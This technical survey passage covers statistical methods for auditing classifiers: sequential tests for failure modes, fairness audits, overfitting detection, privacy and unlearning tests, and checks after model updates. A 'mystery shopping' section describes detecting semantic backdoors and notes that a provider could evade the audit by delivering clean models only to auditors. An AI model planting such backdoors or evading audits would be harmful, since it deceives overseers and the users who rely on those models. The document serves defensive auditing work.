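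Taken literally, the model's hypothesis is extremely demanding for a deterministic image classifier, because the misclassified images form a group. Suppose the classifier must be at least 85% accurate on every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, and it mislabels 1% of images. Those images plus another 4% that it labels correctly form a 5% group on which its accuracy is only 80%. To have no failure mode, the classifier would need an overall error rate of at most 0.15 × 5%, or 0.75%. An auditor can realistically find only groups that share a recognisable feature, such as scans from one machine.

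A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that before case m, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can reject a false hypothesis more often than it may reject a true one, because an auditor who has found no failure mode so far might still find one by case m, and the results so far would look the same either way. The test therefore starts at case m, with a bet that accuracy on the chosen groups is higher than the required accuracy, q. If q is 85%, each correct answer multiplies the stake by at most 1/0.85, so reaching 20 takes at least 19 correct answers. If m is 40, the earliest possible pass comes after nearly 60 cases.

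Even then, the result depends on the quality of the search. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the groups the strategy picks settles below q. An auditor can achieve this by sampling widely and using the results to improve a model of where the system fails. With such a strategy, exactly one of the two hypotheses is true in the limit as m grows, so a pass means no failure mode exists. A real audit has a finite m, so strictly its pass shows only that at least one group the auditor chose from case m onwards met the required accuracy.

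### How the adaptive audit performed

The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues simulated the answers, which let them create a failure mode of known size. In the most severe case, accuracy was between 25% and 40% in chemistry and at least 85%, the required level, in biology and physics. After each answer, the adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the system would answer correctly. It then concentrated on the questions with the lowest predicted accuracy.

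They compared four ways of betting. The simplest always bets on the same accuracy, as in the example above. The second estimates the accuracy from earlier results before each bet, which avoids committing to a bad guess. The other two also divide the stake among many possible starting times, so that losses while the auditor is still learning don't use up the money for later bets. Combining estimated accuracy with divided stakes detected failure modes most often. An auditor who already knew the failure mode's location needed only 15 to 25 questions.

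Auditors with a fixed plan did much worse. One sampled evenly across subjects and levels, and another learned its plan from 30 labelled questions. Both often passed systems that had a failure mode. The test was statistically correct in these cases, because the auditors had not found the failure mode, but a reader could easily mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness. When the system had no failure mode, none of the methods reported one. The better auditors needed more questions to pass a system, because they kept choosing the groups where it was weakest.

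A second experiment audited a real system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and was below the required 83% in 11 of them. Each category is less than 4% of the data, so only a combination of weak categories is large enough to count as a failure mode. The auditor was not given these figures, but it learned to sample the weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

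Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also ran the science experiment without an existing pool of questions, so the auditor chose among questions a language model generated. The auditor can make the same bets here, but the conclusion applies to the cases the language model tends to produce, so a failure mode found this way might make up much less than 5% of real use.

### What an auditor loses by seeing only decisions

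A sequential audit can also show how much the auditor gains from seeing more than labels. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They tested whether the rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points. The auditor queried the classifier on up to 4,000 people from a test set, in random order, and saw either decisions, probabilities or logits.

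After each query, the auditor finds the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by more than 5 points and the best-fitting pair that differ by 5 points or less. The auditor then divides the likelihood of the data under the first pair by its likelihood under the second. The audit stops with a rejection if this ratio reaches 16 and with a pass if it falls to about 0.21. Unlike the stake in the earlier bet, the ratio has no exact error guarantee, because the auditor picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the outcomes. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took the two thresholds from a classic test between two fixed rates and acknowledge that these thresholds are only a working rule here.

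The table shows the average number of queries before the audit stopped. All four classifiers exceeded the limit.

| Data and classifier | True gap | Decisions | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census, well trained | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| California census, briefly trained | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult census data, well trained | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
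| Adult census data, briefly trained | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Auditors who saw only decisions needed roughly three times the resources of those who saw logits, but the audits measured different things. With probabilities or logits, the auditor compared the two groups' average scores, with a separate tolerance for each kind of score. If every woman scored 0.49 and every man 0.51, with a cutoff of 0.5, the groups' decisions would differ by 100 percentage points but their average probabilities by only 0.02. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore describe the score-based versions as proxy audits.

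The advantage also disappeared when the audits covered only people who actually earned more than $50,000. On the California data, both classifiers were within the limit on this measure. The audit usually passed them when it used decisions or probabilities, but was usually inconclusive when it used logits. On the Adult data, the gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, fairly close to the limit, and all three versions of the audit usually ran out of queries. The decision-only version correctly rejected the two classifiers in 20% and 30% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. A fixed-sample audit was right every time, but it used all 3,362 eligible people in the test set, the same people used to determine the correct answer.

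### Testing for overfitting to a public test set

The audits described so far measure a classifier's behaviour, but an auditor may also want to know which data the developer used to build it. Developers often compare many versions of a classifier on the same public test set and publish the best one, which can make its error rate on that set lower than its error rate on new data. Testing the classifier on a fresh sample from the same source would reveal the difference, but an outsider may be unable to collect one.

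Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, propose a test that needs only the public test set. For each image that the classifier labels correctly, it tries to find a slightly shifted copy that the classifier gets wrong. If it finds one, it replaces the original with that copy. Images that the classifier already gets wrong stay as they are. Counting the errors on the new set would exaggerate the error rate, so each error gets a weight:

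estimated error rate = (1/n) Σ 1{f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} · h(xᵢ′), where h(x) = 1/(1 + k(x))

Here n is the number of test images, xᵢ′ is the image after any replacement, and k(x) is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would move to x. Suppose there are ten equally likely images, the classifier mislabels only one, and the procedure moves two of its neighbours onto it. Three of the ten images now count as errors, each with a weight of 1/3, so the calculated error rate is 3/10 × 1/3 = 10%, which matches the true rate.

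If the developer did not use the test set, the ordinary and weighted error rates both equal the true rate on average. The two rates should differ if the developer tuned the classifier to the test images, because the classifier may then get those images right but their shifted copies wrong. In the example, a test set of five images might include both neighbours but not the mislabelled image. The ordinary error rate would then be zero, and the weighted rate would be 2/5 × 1/3, or 13%.

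A small sample can produce such a gap by chance. The test therefore rejects independence at level δ only if the gap exceeds

√(2σ² ln(3/δ)/n) + 4.5 ln(3/δ)/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between an image's weighted and ordinary errors. With 10,000 images, a σ of 0.3 (an invented value) and δ at 5%, the gap has to exceed about one percentage point.

The method assumes that each image has one correct label, that the test images are independent draws, and that a shift changes neither the label nor how likely the image is to occur. The last assumption fails for datasets whose images are centred, so Werpachowski and colleagues exclude MNIST and CIFAR-10. ImageNet classifiers usually crop the centre of a larger picture, so the auditor can shift an image by moving the crop. The test allows shifts of up to 5 pixels in each direction, but computing its weights can require predictions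 for shifts of up to 15 pixels, or 961 crops per image. The test also needs the classifier's confidence, because it picks the shifted copy with the most confident error. It doesn't need the training data or the classifier's parameters.

As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to VGG16 and all 1,271,167 of the ImageNet images used to train it. The test rejected independence with a confidence of 99.9994%. On the ImageNet test set, the p-value was 0.96, so there was no sign of overfitting. For ResNet50, they combined the results of 120 training runs and got a p-value of 1.

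These results are weak evidence that the developers had not overfitted to the test set. When Werpachowski and colleagues used only as many training images as there are test images, their test did not detect that VGG16 had been trained on them either. They acknowledge that the test may be too weak at this sample size. The choice of shifted copies also matters, since the test detected nothing, even with all the training images, when they used the smallest successful shift or a random one.

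### Privacy and unlearning tests

A more sensitive way to look for traces of data is to compare what a training procedure produces with and without them. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, do this with the hockey-stick divergence, an f-divergence with f(t) = max(t − γ, 0). For a finite set of outcomes, it is

HS(P‖Q) = Σ max(pᵢ − γqᵢ, 0)

This is the total variation distance when γ = 1. With a larger γ, an outcome adds nothing to it if its probability under P is at most γ times its probability under Q.

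Under differential privacy, a randomised procedure is private at level ε (here a privacy parameter, not a perturbation budget) if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds if the hockey-stick divergence with γ = e^ε is zero in both directions. Suppose a procedure produces three outcomes with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when it uses a certain record and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when it does not. With γ = 1.4, the divergence is zero in one direction, because 0.7 is 1.4 times 0.5. In the other direction it is 0.08, because removing the record makes the last two outcomes 1.5 and 2 times as likely. The procedure is private at level ε only if e^ε is at least 2, so ε must be at least 0.69.

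Ribero and colleagues use a kernel to estimate how much more likely each output is under one distribution than under the other, and then run a permutation test. They tried it on six procedures with known privacy errors, at a 5% significance level. With 5,000 outputs, the test detected three of the errors in at least 99.5% of runs but the other three in only 9% to 17.5%, so failing to find a violation is weak evidence that a procedure is private. An earlier hockey-stick test never detected the second three. A permutation test guarantees its false alarm rate only if the two distributions are identical, but a private procedure may produce different ones, so a rejection close to the permitted limit needs more caution than the 5% level suggests.

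The same method can check machine unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of certain training examples without retraining from scratch. Under a common definition, unlearning succeeds if the resulting models are statistically indistinguishable from models trained without those examples. Ribero and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, applied several simple unlearning methods to ten images, and compared the results with retrained networks. With ε = 0, MMD and the hockey-stick test rejected every method in every run. They also rejected networks retrained without the ten images whenever the retraining used a different batch size or half as many steps. Because those networks had not been trained on the images, the tests had detected a harmless difference in training.

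Ribero and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. A three-sample test based on MMD never rejected the retrained networks, as it should. It always rejected three unlearning methods, including fine-tuning and pruning, and never rejected a fourth, which trains on random labels. Passing this test does not prove forgetting, because a method could keep some trace of the images and still pass by moving the models a little more than halfway towards the retrained ones.

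### Mystery shopping for backdoors

The developer may also have trained the model on data that nobody requested. A classifier with a semantic backdoor assigns a chosen label to an unrelated kind of natural image, for example labelling pictures of furniture as "truck". It classifies other images normally, so it passes tests on ordinary images, and there is no fixed pattern of pixels to search for.

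Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a company that trains classifiers. The audit works as follows:

1. The authority chooses a dataset and a training recipe, and orders a classifier from the company.
2. On its own computers, it trains 14 clean classifiers with the same data and recipe. It trains another 14 with backdoors of its own.
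3. It measures how far the delivered classifier's outputs are from those of each clean classifier, and takes the median distance as the score.
4. It rejects the delivered classifier if the score exceeds a threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored classifiers.

The authority does not need to know which backdoor the company might use. Berta and colleagues compared several distances between predictions, including KL divergence. The most reliable measure combined the cosine distance between logits, which compares their directions, with the standard deviation of this distance across images.

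Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, summarises the results. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, J was 0.86, or two mistakes among the 28 classifiers. When the authority asked for adversarial training, J rose to 1, meaning no mistakes. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, J was 0.86 with ordinary training, 1 with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, and 0.86 at 8/255. Existing backdoor detectors mostly did much worse, probably because many search for small trigger patterns.

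These figures come from ordinary test images. Berta and colleagues recommend artificial images, generated to resemble possible backdoor inputs, but on these two datasets the test images did at least as well at every level of robustness. The number of classifiers is also small, so even with no false alarms among 14 clean classifiers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the FPR is about 19%.

The audit covers only the classifier that the authority ordered, so a company that recognises the order could deliver a clean classifier and still put backdoors in those it trains for other customers.

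The audits of training data differ greatly in what they require:

| Question | Data the auditor needs | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer overfit to the test set? | The labelled test set | Labels and confidence for shifted images |
| Does a procedure protect privacy? | Two datasets that differ in one record | Hundreds or thousands of outputs from each |
| Has a model forgotten some examples? | The training data, with and without those examples | Original, unlearned and retrained models from repeated training |
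| Did the company add a backdoor? | The full training set and recipe, plus unrelated images | The delivered classifier's logits, and computers to train 28 others |

Of these, only the overfitting test suits an outsider who has a finished classifier but no training data, and its power is the least convincing.

### When the provider updates the model

The results of all these audits apply only to the version of the classifier that the auditor tested. Online services can replace a classifier at any time, and the new version may fail where the old one did not.

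An auditor can keep betting after an update. The stake is still valid evidence against the claim that every version so far has met the limit, but a stake of 20 does not show which version exceeded it. A good early version can also delay the detection of a bad later one. In the bet against a 1% failure rate, 500 passes in a row reduce the stake to about a billionth. If the next version fails on every input, the auditor needs 15 failures to reject the claim, instead of the two needed from a stake of 1.

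Starting again with a full stake after each update solves this problem but adds another chance of a false rejection. With 12 monthly versions, all within the limit, the chance of at least one false rejection could reach 46%. The auditor can instead divide the original stake into 12 parts and bet one on each version. Each part must then grow 240-fold to reach 20, which takes four failures in a row instead of two, but the chance of any false rejection over the year is at most 5%.

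This assumes that the auditor knows when updates happen. To detect them, the auditor can store the model's answers to random inputs and submit the same inputs again later. If an update changes the label on 1% of inputs, 300 stored inputs will reveal it about 95% of the time. Comparing logits instead of labels can reveal smaller changes. A provider that logs queries could recognise the repeated inputs and return the old answers, so the auditor also needs fresh labelled inputs. These can show whether the current version meets the limit, but not whether it is the version that passed the audit. Someone with access to the weights would have to check that by comparing them with a record made during the audit.
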